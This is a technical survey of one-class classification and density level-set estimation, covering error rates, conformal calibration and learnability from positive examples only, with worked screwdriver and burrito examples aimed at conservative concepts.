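Devroye and Wise proposed perhaps the simplest estimator in 1980. It puts a ball of fixed radius around every example and accepts anything inside a ball. They wanted to detect whether a manufacturing process was out of control, an application that *A fully data-driven method for estimating density level sets* (Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves, 2014) also mentions. For the six screwdrivers of 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 and 21 cm, a radius of 1 cm gives a region from 9 to 14 cm and from 19 to 22 cm. With a radius above 3.5 cm, the balls fill the gap between 13 and 20 cm.

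This method estimates the support, which is roughly the region where the density is above zero. The estimate approaches the support if the radius shrinks as examples accumulate, slowly enough that the number of examples in each ball keeps growing. But the support may be much larger than a tight region with 95% coverage, and for a normal distribution it is the whole line. The method also can't discount a mislabelled example. If someone labels a 16 cm pencil as a screwdriver, the method will accept every length from 15 to 17 cm, however many correct examples are added, as long as the radius stays the same.

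A plug-in estimator, which applies a threshold to an estimated density as in the first screwdriver example, avoids this by requiring more than one nearby example. Rigollet and Vert point out that this method is easy to use because the program has to estimate the density only once and can then try any threshold.

Cadre, in *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, worked out exactly how large the error is when there are many examples. For a region L̂ estimated from n examples with bandwidth h and d measurements per item,

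$$\sqrt{nh^d}\;\mu(\hat L\,\triangle\,L)\ \to\ \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\pi}\int K^2}\ \int_{\partial L}\frac{dS}{\|\nabla p\|}$$

Here ∂L is the boundary of the true level set, and ‖∇p‖ is the slope of the density there. At a point on the boundary, the error of the density estimate is roughly normal with variance λ∫K²/(nhᵈ), and the average size of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Dividing this average size by the slope gives the distance by which the estimated boundary misses the true one. Adding up these distances over the boundary gives the volume that the estimated set wrongly includes or leaves out. This volume is therefore large if the boundary is long, or if the density crosses the threshold at a gentle slope.

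The theorem requires a density with two continuous derivatives and a slope that is never zero on the boundary. The bandwidth must also be small enough that the blur from smoothing is negligible compared with the random error. Cadre proves a similar result for when the user specifies the coverage instead of the threshold, but it requires two or more measurements per item and somewhat stronger conditions. In this case, the program chooses the threshold so that the region where the estimated density exceeds it has the specified coverage, as calculated from the estimated density.

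### Searching for a region directly

Excess-mass methods skip the density estimate. They take the share of examples in each candidate region, subtract λ times the region's volume, and choose the region with the highest score. For the six screwdrivers and a threshold λ of 0.05 per centimetre, the best single interval is 10 to 13 cm, which scores 4/6 − 0.15 ≈ 0.52. If a region may have two pieces, the best is 10 to 13 cm together with 20 to 21 cm, which scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it may have any number of pieces, the best is just the six lengths themselves, which contain every example, have no volume and score 1. That region is again the useless list of original examples, so someone has to restrict the candidate regions in advance.

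Many theorems restrict the sets to convex or star-shaped regions. A region is star-shaped if its whole interior is visible from some central point. Cadre notes that Tsybakov proved in 1997 that excess-mass estimators have the best possible convergence rates for star-shaped level sets. Cadre also objects that such a region can't have separate pieces, and that searching for one takes a lot of computation. A star-shaped region would have to include the gap between the short and long screwdrivers or leave out one of the two groups.

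A correct restriction helps a lot, though. Berthet and Einmahl prove that if the level set is convex and belongs to a sufficiently small class of convex candidates, such as ellipsoids, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3) whatever the number of measurements. A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose the chosen boundary is off by a distance e. The misplaced strip has width e, and its density differs from λ by an amount proportional to e, so the loss of excess mass is proportional to e². The strip's probability is also proportional to e, so the share of examples that falls in it varies by chance by about √(e/n). This variation hides any smaller loss. Setting e² equal to √(e/n) gives e = n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many examples.

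This holds for 20 measurements as well as for two, although an ellipsoid in 20 dimensions has 230 adjustable numbers and may need many more examples to begin with. The rate also holds only if the level set is one of the candidates. If members form two separate groups, an ellipsoid will include the space between them or leave one group out, however many examples there are.

Minimum-volume methods pick the smallest candidate region with enough coverage. In 1997, Polonik proved how they behave as the number of examples goes to infinity. Scott and Nowak added guarantees for a finite number of examples. Their rule picks the smallest candidate that contains at least a share α − φ of the examples, where α is the coverage wanted and φ is a tolerance. Suppose that for every candidate, the share of examples it contains is within φ of its true coverage. Then the smallest candidate with a true coverage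 of α qualifies, so the rule can't pick anything larger. The candidate it picks contains at least a share α − φ of the examples, so its true coverage is at least α − 2φ.

For N candidates, the supposition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$\varphi=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For example, a square can be divided into 100 equal cells, with all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cells as candidates. The program can easily find the best combination by taking the fullest cells first. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, φ is about 0.06, so a program aiming for 95% coverage gets at least 83%, with no more volume than the smallest combination that covers 95%. With ten divisions of each measurement, the same tolerance requires about 95,000 examples for three measurements (1,000 cells) and about 10²² for 20 measurements.

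This guarantee requires the examples to be independent, but their distribution need not be smooth or even have a density. However, it compares the chosen region only with the other candidates, and if the cells are large, all the candidates may be much larger than the true minimum-volume set.

Scott and Nowak also let the user choose whether the error affects coverage or volume. With α = 80% and φ = 0.06, the rule above requires the set to contain 74% of the examples. It guarantees at least 68% coverage, with no more volume than the best 80% candidate. A stricter version requires 86% of the examples and guarantees the full 80% coverage, but the volume may be as large as that of the best 92% candidate. The first version is the right one for a conservative concept, because it guarantees the limit on volume and any error leads to false rejections instead.

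To get closer to the true minimum-volume set, the candidate sets have to become finer as examples accumulate. Scott and Nowak do this with decision trees that repeatedly cut the space in half. If the density is bounded and the boundary is not too irregular, the error, measured as excess volume plus missing coverage, shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of measurements. If only d′ of the measurements are relevant, and d′ is at least two, the exponent improves to 1/d′, even if the relevant ones are unknown. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error with 20 measurements takes about a million times as many examples, or four times as many if only two of the measurements are relevant.

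A measurement counts as irrelevant here only if the density is constant over its whole range. The colour of a screwdriver's handle would be irrelevant if screwdrivers came in every colour equally often, but the botulinum content of a burrito is highly relevant. A conservative concept should stay close to the examples in every respect in which they agree, and each of these respects counts towards d′.

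### Turning the problem into ordinary classification

The risk that Steinwart and colleagues defined treats non-members as random draws from the reference measure. One can take this literally. The program labels the real examples as positive, generates artificial items from the reference measure, labels those as negative, and trains an ordinary two-class classifier. Practitioners were already doing this as a rule of thumb, and Steinwart and colleagues showed when it works. The real examples need a total weight of 1/(1+ρ) and the artificial ones ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ is the density threshold relative to the reference measure. The probability that an item with relative density r is a real example is then

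$$\frac{r}{r+\rho}$$

which is above one half exactly when r is above ρ. A good classifier therefore finds the level set.

If the reference measure is uniform from 0 to 40 cm, a threshold of 0.05 per centimetre corresponds to ρ = 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the real screwdrivers get a third of the weight and the artificial lengths get two thirds. At 11 cm, where the estimated density was 0.156, r is 6.24 and the probability is about 76%. At 16.5 cm, in the gap, the probability is below 1%.

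Steinwart and colleagues used this idea to build a support vector machine that provably finds the level set as data accumulate. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, used artificial negatives to find regions with a chosen coverage. Artificial negatives become less useful as the number of measurements per item grows, because few of them land near the boundary. *Semi-supervised novelty detection* describes how to replace them with real unlabelled items, which may include anomalies, but a purely one-class problem has no such items.

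The reduction also provides a score for comparing detectors. Unlike the volume of the symmetric difference, excess mass can be estimated from held-out positive examples and a known reference measure. Suppose tests on 100 held-out screwdrivers confirm the coverages estimated earlier. The two pieces totaling 8 cm then score 0.88 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.48, and the single 13 cm interval scores 0.94 − 0.05 × 13 = 0.29. The standard error of each coverage is about 0.03, so the two pieces are clearly better. However, we can't use the score to determine how far the better region is from the best possible one, because we don't know the highest excess mass any region could have.

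### How fast the volume error shrinks

Rigollet and Vert calculated how quickly a plug-in estimator approaches the true level set. The rate depends on two properties of the density near the threshold.

One is its smoothness, β. Roughly, a density of smoothness 1 has no sudden jumps or infinitely steep slopes, and a density of smoothness 2 also has a slope that changes gradually. The higher β is, the more accurately nearby examples indicate the density at a point. The density needs this smoothness only where its value is close to the threshold λ. Elsewhere it can be much rougher, because the program only has to determine whether the density is above or below λ.

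The other property is the margin exponent γ. It describes how much volume has a density close to λ without being equal to it:

$$\mu\{x: 0<|p(x)-\lambda|\le\varepsilon\}\ \le\ c\,\varepsilon^{\gamma}\quad\text{for small }\varepsilon$$

If the density crosses the threshold at a nonzero slope, halving ε halves this volume, so γ = 1. If the density flattens out as it reaches the threshold, as at a rounded peak, γ is smaller and many points are hard to classify.

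The rate follows from these two properties in three steps. Smoothing with bandwidth h blurs the density by about h^β, and the random error is about 1/√(nhᵈ). The two balance when h is about n^(−1/(2β+d)), which leaves a density error of about n^(−β/(2β+d)). A program with this error misplaces hardly any points except those whose density is within about that distance of λ, and the margin condition limits their volume. With a logarithm that comes from the shift in the threshold, Rigollet and Vert's bound on the expected volume of the symmetric difference is proportional to

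$$\left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{-\gamma\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

They also assume that the examples are independent, that the density is bounded, and that the user knows λ, which must be above zero.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, the exponent is 2/(4+d). The bound on the shortfall in excess mass has twice that exponent, because misplaced points near the threshold add little to the shortfall. The table shows the factor by which the number of examples must grow to halve each bound, ignoring the logarithm.

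| Measurements per item | To halve the volume error | To halve the excess-mass shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 23 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 128 | 11 |
| 20 | 4,096 | 64 |

The logarithm increases the number of examples needed to halve the volume bound. Starting from 1,000 examples, halving it takes about 11 times as many with two measurements and about 9,500 times as many with 20.

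These are upper bounds, and the true error may shrink faster. Rigollet and Vert prove that no method can beat their rate when γβ is at most 1, but their proof does not cover this case, where γβ is 2. Under the extra assumption that the level set is convex, and with the right candidates, Berthet and Einmahl's result still gives a factor of 8 with 20 measurements. Without such assumptions, the table gives little reason to expect that a boundary can be located accurately in 20 dimensions.

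### Spikes and islands

A region can have almost the right volume and still be badly wrong in one place. Suppose the true level set is a disc of radius 1, and the estimate is that disc plus a second disc of radius 0.01, centred 5 units from the first disc's centre. The volume error is a ten-thousandth of the first disc's area. But a system that searches the accepted region for the point that best meets its objective may choose one in the small disc.

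The Hausdorff distance catches such mistakes. For every point in either region, measure the distance to the nearest point in the other region, and take the largest of these distances. In the example it is 4.01, and it would hardly shrink if the island became smaller. Singh, Scott and Nowak (2009), in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, prove that the best possible rate for this error is

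$$\left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{-1/(d+2a)}$$

where the difference between the density and the threshold grows at least as fast as the distance from the boundary raised to the power a. A definite slope corresponds to a = 1. Halving the error then takes about 16 times as many examples with two measurements and about 4 million times as many with 20, again without the logarithm.

These numbers are much worse than 8 and 4,096 mostly because Singh and colleagues assume less smoothness. They don't assume that the slope changes gradually. If we set β = 1 in Rigollet and Vert's formula, the volume error has the same exponent as the Hausdorff error. Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, assume more smoothness and obtain exponents of 1/3 and 1/12 for the Hausdorff error, which again give 8 and 4,096. So ruling out stray islands doesn't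 necessarily take many more examples than getting the volume right.

It does require assumptions about the shape of the true level set. Singh and colleagues assume that the set isn't arbitrarily narrow anywhere, which excludes sharp cusps, very thin ribbons and very small islands. They point out that no finite sample could reveal arbitrarily small features. If a rare breed of cat forms a tiny island of its own, an estimator may miss it completely and have a large Hausdorff error. This mistake is a false rejection, which does little harm to a conservative concept.

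Their estimator is a histogram that accepts each cell whose estimated density is at least the threshold. The difficult part is choosing the cell size, because large cells blur the boundary and small ones contain too few examples. For each size, the program looks for a cell in which every part has an estimated density close to the threshold, because the boundary probably runs through such a cell. It measures how close the match is, adds a penalty for random error, and picks the size with the lowest total. The program therefore doesn't require the value of a in advance. It also doesn't require a single connected region, unlike many earlier estimators with guarantees for the Hausdorff distance.

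### Inner regions

If we know how far off a density estimate can be, we can build a region that lies inside the true level set. Suppose that the estimate is within D of the true density everywhere. Wherever it is at least λ + D, the true density must be at least λ. Wherever the true density is at least λ, the estimate must be at least λ − D. Therefore

$$\{\hat p\ge\lambda+D\}\ \subseteq\ L\ \subseteq\ \{\hat p\ge\lambda-D\}$$

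If the assumption holds with 95% probability, the inner and outer regions together form a 95% confidence region for the level set. The inner region is the conservative choice because it accepts only items with strong enough evidence.

For the screwdrivers, with a bandwidth of 1 cm, a threshold of 0.05 and D = 0.03, the inner region covers about 9.5 to 13.5 cm and 19.5 to 21.5 cm. Its total length is about 6 cm, compared with 8 cm for the ordinary estimate and 10.5 cm for the outer region. The estimated coverage falls from 88% to 76%. This D is too small for six examples, since the standard error of the density estimate at the threshold is about 0.05. With a realistic margin, the inner region would be much smaller.

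Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2014) combine this idea with an assumption about shape. Their program sorts the examples into those whose estimated density is clearly above the threshold, those clearly below it, and those too close to the threshold to tell. It then fills in the space between the clearly high examples, except for any place that a ball of radius r can cover without covering any of those examples. A larger ball fits into fewer gaps, so it leaves a larger region. The program finds the largest r for which the filled region contains none of the clearly low examples, then uses a fixed fraction of that radius to be safe.

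Suppose the mislabelled 16 cm pencil is among the screwdrivers. With a bandwidth of 1 cm, the estimated density is about 0.058 at 16 cm and above 0.09 at each of the six real lengths. If the threshold is 0.075 and the margin 0.01, the density is clearly low at the pencil and clearly high at the screwdrivers. On a line, a ball of radius r is an interval of length 2r, so it fits into the gap between 13 and 20 cm if r is at most 3.5 cm. A ball of half that radius, 1.75 cm, fits into the gap but not between screwdrivers 1 cm apart. The accepted region is therefore 10 to 13 cm and 20 to 21 cm. The program has used the pencil as evidence of where the boundary should not go, while Devroye and Wise's method would have put a ball around it.

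Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves prove that, with probability one, the region lies entirely inside the true level set from some number of examples onwards. They assume that the density is smooth and has a definite slope near the threshold. However, nobody can tell from the data whether they have reached that number. The margin also contains a constant that must be large enough, and how large depends on the unknown density. This result is weaker than a 95% guarantee for a given set of 1,000 examples, but once it holds, the region can err only by leaving out part of the level set.

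### Which assumptions positive examples can test

Positive examples can reveal some failures of independence. If we know when and where each burrito was made, we can check whether burritos from the same kitchen resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. But we can't tell from the examples whether there are kitchens nobody sampled, or whether next year's burritos will be like this year's.

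Smoothness is even harder to test. If we divide the space into a million cells of equal probability, a set of 1,000 examples leaves at least 999,000 of them empty. If the density changed within one cell chosen in advance, the chance that any example fell there would be only about 0.1%. The change might be a narrow spike of high density, which the estimator would miss, causing a few false rejections. It might also be a hole in the middle of the level set, a precise combination of measurements that no real screwdriver has. Every estimator described here would probably fill in such a hole, and only the assumption that the density is smooth rules it out. This may be the most important assumption for a conservative concept, because an object in such a hole could look normal and still be dangerous.

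Positive examples cannot determine the threshold, because it depends on how common non-members are and how much harm they do. Rigollet and Vert leave its choice outside their theory. Scott and Nowak argue that users should specify the coverage instead. Users can then check whether the region achieves that coverage on held-out positive examples from the right distribution, but they still have to decide how many false rejections are tolerable.

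Positive examples also cannot generally show whether the data are clean. Suppose that 5% of the supposed screwdrivers are pencils. If their lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 40 cm, they add only 0.00125 per centimetre to the density and hardly change the level set at a threshold of 0.05. If they are all between 16 and 16.5 cm, they add 0.1 per centimetre there, twice the threshold, and the level set of the contaminated data includes them. Collecting more data from the same source would only make the estimator more likely to accept them.

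## What can be proved about errors when no negative example is seen

Level-set theorems limit the volume of the accepted region, which is only a stand-in for false acceptances. A simple procedure limits false rejections for any detector and any number of measurements, but limiting false acceptances requires an assumption about the concept or the non-members, or data that includes non-members.

### Calibrating false rejections

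Suppose someone has trained a detector that gives every item a score, with lower scores for stranger items. The detector can be a support vector machine, a density estimate or anything else. They then set aside 99 more screwdrivers that played no part in the training. Conformal calibration, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compares a new item x with these n = 99 calibration examples:

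$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(X_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here s is the score, and # counts the calibration examples that score as low as x or lower. The program rejects x if p(x) is at most 0.05, which happens when at most four calibration examples score that low. If x is a real screwdriver, it is one of 100 screwdrivers in random order, so without ties its score is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the lowest five, and so is wrongly rejected, is exactly 5%.

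The argument requires only that old and new positives are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 items is equally likely. It doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of measurements. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as *ConfHit* (2026) notes in its account of the same formula. The condition may fail if the new burritos come from a kitchen that nobody sampled.

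The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and each user has only one. With 99 examples, about 44% of calibration sets give a false rejection rate above 5%, and about 2.5% give a rate above 10%. A more careful user could reject an item only if at most one of the 99 examples scores as low as it does. The rate is then below 5% for about 96% of calibration sets, but the accepted region is larger. Bates and colleagues derive corrections of this kind that hold for all thresholds at once.

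The errors on different items are also linked, because they all depend on the same calibration set. This matters when someone tests whether a batch contains any outliers. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, is meant to raise a false alarm for 5% of clean batches. Bates and colleagues prove that the rate is about 20.5% when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large.

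None of this limits what else the detector accepts. A rule that accepts every object satisfies the bound. So does a detector that ignores the object and scores it at random, and that detector accepts 95% of pencils.

### Why false acceptances are different

A learner that sees only positives learns the same region whatever the non-members are like. If the region contains even one possible non-member, all the non-members that turn up later could be copies of it, and the false acceptance rate would be 100%. A bound below 100% that holds for every distribution of non-members therefore requires a region that contains no possible non-members.

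More positive examples can't guarantee that a learner will tell members from non-members. Suppose that members are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every non-member has the same value x, which was picked uniformly at random from that range and which no member has. Even after a million examples, the learner can't identify x, because it hasn't seen most of the other values either. If it accepts a fraction v of the interval, it rejects a fraction 1 − v of the members and accepts x with probability v. The two error rates add up to 1 on average, however the learner chooses the region, which is no better than tossing a coin for each item.

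This is an extreme version of the hole in the level set that smoothness assumptions rule out. It also settled a conjecture about out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs from a different source than the training data. One-class classification is the special case with a single known class. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) asks when a learner can approach the lowest error that its class of rules allows. If members and non-members can overlap, the best rule depends on where the non-members are common, so no learner can find it in every case. The paper also proves that learning can fail when the two don't overlap.

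They conjectured that it would succeed if some rule in the class made no errors and the class had a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in a class can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary learning, with labelled examples of both kinds, a finite VC dimension is enough. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved the conjecture with a class of VC dimension 1, in which each rule accepts every point in the interval from 0 to 1 except one.

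In an extended version of the earlier work, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) give exact conditions for when learning is possible in several settings. If there are finitely many possible distributions of members, learning is possible exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, for each distribution of members, a single rule must come close to the lowest possible rate of both kinds of error, whichever of the permitted non-members turn up. If the rules are fully connected neural networks and members and non-members don't overlap, learning is possible exactly when the number of possible items is finite.

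Digital images meet that last condition because they come from a finite set, but the set can be too large for the theorem to be of much practical use. A 256-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about 10⁶¹⁶ possible values. In a finite set, even a learner that accepts only the exact items it has seen will eventually have seen nearly all the common members. The theorem therefore allows the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", provided that examples keep coming until almost no new cases are left.

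### Accepting only what every hypothesis accepts

A learner can avoid all false acceptances if it knows a class of hypotheses that includes the true concept. It keeps every hypothesis that contains all the examples, and accepts exactly the items that all of these hypotheses contain. These items form the closure of the examples. The true concept is one of the remaining hypotheses, so it contains every item in the closure.

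In the number game, suppose the candidates are "odd numbers from a to b" and "primes from a to b", for any a and b. After the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, the closure is the primes from 3 to 19, which adds 7, 11 and 17. If the concept was the odd numbers, the closure wrongly leaves out numbers such as 9 but includes none that it shouldn't. The bare list of examples must not be a candidate, because the closure would then be just that list.

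For items with several measurements, a simple class consists of boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each measurement. The closure is the smallest box around the examples, and it lies inside the true box. To limit its false rejections, take each of the 2d faces of the true box, where d is the number of measurements. Along the inside of each face, mark the thinnest strip that has a probability of at least ε/2d. If every strip contains an example, the part that the learned box leaves out has a probability of at most ε. The chance that n independent examples all miss a given strip is at most

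$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2d}\right)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$$

There are 2d strips, so the chance that any of them is empty is at most 2d times this, which is at most δ if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

With ε and δ both 0.05, 351 examples are enough for two measurements and about 15,200 for 50. The number needed grows far more slowly with dimension than in the level-set theorems. The average false rejection rate is lower still, at most 2d/(n + 1), because a new member falls outside the learned box only if it has the smallest or largest value of some measurement among all n + 1 items. For 50 measurements, 1,999 examples bring this bound down to 5%.

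The box also handles the burrito example better than a minimum-volume set does. No good burrito contains botulinum, so the box's upper limit for botulinum is zero, and its limits on length exclude the two-metre burrito. If the true concept is a box, a system that searches the whole accepted region for the worst item will find only members.

But the true concept may not be a box. Suppose two preservatives are harmless separately but poisonous together. If some of the good burritos contain one and some contain the other, the smallest box also accepts a burrito with plenty of both. New positive examples would never expose the mistake, because none of them contain both.

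### Why half-planes fail

A half-plane contains everything on one side of a straight line, and it looks even simpler than a box. The intersection of all half-planes that contain the examples is their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. If the members lie on a circle, the hull touches the circle only at the examples, so it rejects every new member.

A learner that accepts points it has not seen does no better. Suppose a circle has 1,000 points, of which 999 are equally common members and one, chosen at random, accounts for all the non-members. A straight line can separate that point from the others, so the concept is a half-plane. After 100 examples, at least 900 points are still unseen, and the learner cannot tell which of them is the non-member. If it accepts all the unseen points, it accepts every non-member. If it accepts none, it rejects about 90%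 of the members. If it accepts half, it rejects about 45% of the members and has an even chance of accepting the non-member. The two error rates add up to at least about 0.9 on average, and the total approaches 1 as the number of points on the circle grows.

Gereb-Graus proved in 1989 that a class is learnable from positive examples alone if and only if the class of finite intersections of its hypotheses has finite VC dimension. Here the learner may output any region, and the number of examples may depend on the class but not on the distribution. Boxes in d dimensions are learnable in this sense, because intersecting them gives boxes, whose VC dimension is 2d. Half-planes are not, because their intersections include all convex polygons, which can pick out every subset of any finite set of points on a circle and so have infinite VC dimension.

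Garov and Chaudhuri look for conditions under which the closure idea works for other shapes. One condition is a gap, meaning that every non-member is more than a distance τ from every member. It is then safe to accept everything within τ of an example, which is Devroye and Wise's estimator with radius τ. Another condition is that the members fill a convex region and have a density, which rules out the circle. The convex hull is then safe and eventually covers nearly all the members.

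These results give the number of examples in advance only when the gap and a limit on how far apart members can be are both known. Otherwise the learner can keep collecting positives until its region rejects few enough fresh ones, since it already knows that the region contains no non-members. This may take a very long time. In 20 dimensions, covering a cube with sides of length 10τ takes more than 10²⁰ balls of radius τ. The learner also can't determine the width of the gap from positive examples.

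### From Natarajan to set theory

Natarajan, who began this line of work in 1987, required more of the learner than Gereb-Graus's theorem does. The learner had to be proper, meaning that it outputs a hypothesis from the class, and it could make no false acceptances. Natarajan proved that this is possible only if the closure always belongs to the class, as it does for boxes. By 1995, Gereb-Graus, Shvaytser and Kivinen had worked out what happens when the learner may output regions that are not in the class. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes the results as showing that almost no interesting class is learnable.

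Lee and colleagues get around this with extra data. Their learner sees positive examples and also unlabelled samples from a reference distribution D, which need not be the true distribution D* of members and non-members together. For every set of items S, they assume that

$$D^*(S)\ \le\ \frac1\sigma\,D(S)^{1/q}$$

for known numbers σ, between 0 and 1, and q, at least 1. In other words, whatever is very rare in the reference samples must also be rare in use. If half of the reference samples come from the true distribution and the rest are junk, the condition holds with σ = ½ and q = 1.

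The condition defeats the trick with the circle. If half of all the items in use sit on a single bad point, that point must have a probability of at least 1/4 in this reference distribution. It will turn up again and again in the reference samples but never among the positives, so the learner can tell that it is bad. Lee and colleagues prove that every class with a finite VC dimension V becomes learnable. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed from each source is

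$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}}$$

where ε is now the total error rate. Halving ε takes four times as many samples if q = 1 and 16 times as many if q = 2. The learner can't simply pick any hypothesis that fits the positives, since "accept everything" would fit them. It instead solves a series of constrained optimisation problems, and its output may lie outside the class. They show that no proper learner can succeed in this setting.

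This result is strong for items that arrive by some ordinary process, but much weaker for a system that designs its own items. Such a system may repeatedly produce an object that practically never occurs in the reference samples, which violates the condition.

Natarajan also conjectured that even if a proper learner could make a few false acceptances, the closure would still have to belong to the class. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) refute this in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* with a class made up of {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more. After many examples, all of them 1s and 2s and with both present, the closure is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. A proper learner can instead pick j at random from 100 numbers, each 3 or more, and output {1, 2, j}. It accepts any particular wrong number with probability at most 1%, so its expected rate of false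 acceptance is also at most 1%.

They prove that a class has a proper learner, possibly a randomised one, if and only if it has finite VC dimension and a property they call uniform exterior separability, which makes this trick possible. This property requires that, for any tolerance, say 1%, and any set of examples, there is a list of hypotheses that all fit the examples, such that no item outside the closure belongs to more than 1% of them. The length of the list may depend on the tolerance but not on the examples. The learner picks a hypothesis from the list at random, so it is unlikely to accept any given item outside the closure.

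This is a poor choice for a conservative concept, because a system searching the accepted region can find the random extra number, even though that number rarely turns up by chance. The closure {1, 2} is safer unless the hypothesis must come from the class.

Some classes are learnable only with random choices. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) proved that, for one class, the existence of a proper learner without random choices can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. The class is built from an infinite set A and an infinite list of extra items called markers. Each concept is either a single item or all of A together with one marker. After two different examples from A, the closure is A, which is not in the class. A proper learner must therefore either add a marker it hasn't seen or return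 a single item and reject most of the members.

A randomised learner picks the marker at random. A deterministic learner has to choose it from the details of the sample, so that no marker comes up too often. This is possible if A is no larger than the set of real numbers. If A is vastly larger, a theorem by Erdős and Rado shows that A has an infinite subset on which the learner always does the same thing. If it always adds the same marker, the non-members may all lie at that marker. For a certain size in between, the axioms of set theory do not settle which case applies.

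None of this affects a detector on a computer, because its possible inputs form a finite or countable set. For all such sets, the same work gives a complete answer with three conditions: the class has finite VC dimension, it is uniformly exterior separable, and it contains the closure of every single example. The third condition is necessary because the examples may all be identical, and the sample then has no variation to use in place of random choices.

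### What unlabelled data can add

A drawer of unsorted tools contains some non-members, even if nobody has labelled them. Let π be their share. *Semi-supervised novelty detection* compares the density of the drawer's items, h_X, with the density of known members, h₀. If h₁ is the density of the non-members,

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}$$

The left side increases with h₁/h₀, the ratio that the best possible test would use. So an ordinary classifier trained to separate the drawer from the known members, with a limit on false rejections, is also the best detector of non-members, and training it doesn't require the value of π.

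Suppose that 5% of screwdrivers are between 10 and 10.5 cm long, and that the drawer's items are 80% screwdrivers and 20% pencil stubs, with every stub in that range. A density level set with a threshold of 0.05 per centimetre would accept the range, because screwdrivers are common there. But the range contains 24% of the drawer's items (0.8 × 5% + 20%), nearly five times the share among screwdrivers. Rejecting it would catch every stub and wrongly reject 5% of the screwdrivers.

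Errors in the comparison are multiplied by 1/π, where π is the fraction of non-members in the drawer, so they grow a hundredfold if that fraction is 1%. The method also doesn't show how many non-members the detector accepts. The drawer might contain 20% stubs, or 40% non-members, half of them stubs and half items with exactly the same measurements as real screwdrivers. The distribution of measurements is the same in both cases, but the detector catches all the non-members in the first and only a little over half in the second.

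An upper limit on π settles the matter. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, call items from unknown categories aliens and write α for their share in the unlabelled data. For any threshold, let F₀ be the share of clean items that the detector accepts and F_m the share of unlabelled items. The share of aliens it accepts is then

$$F_a=\frac{F_m-(1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}$$

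Suppose the detector accepts 95% of clean items and 87% of unlabelled ones, and that α, the share of aliens among the unlabelled items, is 10%. It then accepts (0.87 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1 = 15% of aliens. Using an upper limit of 20% for α would give 55%, which is safe because it overstates the error. Using 9% would give about 6%, which is too low. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper limit on α is enough, as long as the detector accepts at least as large a share of clean items as of unlabelled ones at every threshold.

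Their guarantee holds for a finite number of examples. To aim for a detection rate of 95% and be sure of 90%, with 95% confidence, their formula requires

$$n>\frac12\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^2\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

with δ and ε both 0.05. This comes to about 7,900 clean and 7,900 unlabelled examples if half of the unlabelled items are aliens. It rises to about 315,000 of each if α is 10% and to 35 million if α is 1%. In their experiments on artificial data with nine measurements, the detection rate often fell below the 95% target when the data sets were small or aliens were rare.

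This guarantee limits missed aliens, whereas conformal calibration limits false alarms. It holds for any number of measurements. A bad detector still meets it but raises many false alarms, and even a rule that rejects everything would satisfy it. The guarantee also requires future aliens to come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled data. A biologist who sorts insects from the same river every year may be able to rely on that assumption, but an engineer worried about a new kind of object can't.

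### Rejecting rare patterns

Siddiqui and colleagues' theory of rare-pattern detection, which Taylor and colleagues recommended for conservative concepts, avoids assumptions about where aliens come from by changing the detector's goal. Someone lists patterns in advance, such as "the shaft is between 15 and 16 cm long". The detector must flag every item that fits a rare pattern and leave alone any item whose patterns are all clearly common.

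Suppose each item has 50 measurements, and each measurement is divided into ten ranges, which makes 500 patterns. By a standard inequality, about 50,000 examples are enough to estimate all 500 frequencies to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A program can then reject every item with a pattern that at most 2% of the examples fit. If the estimates are that accurate, it will reject every item that fits a pattern with a true frequency of 1% or less. Five measurements would require about 38,000 examples, so adding the other 45 increases the number needed by only about a third.

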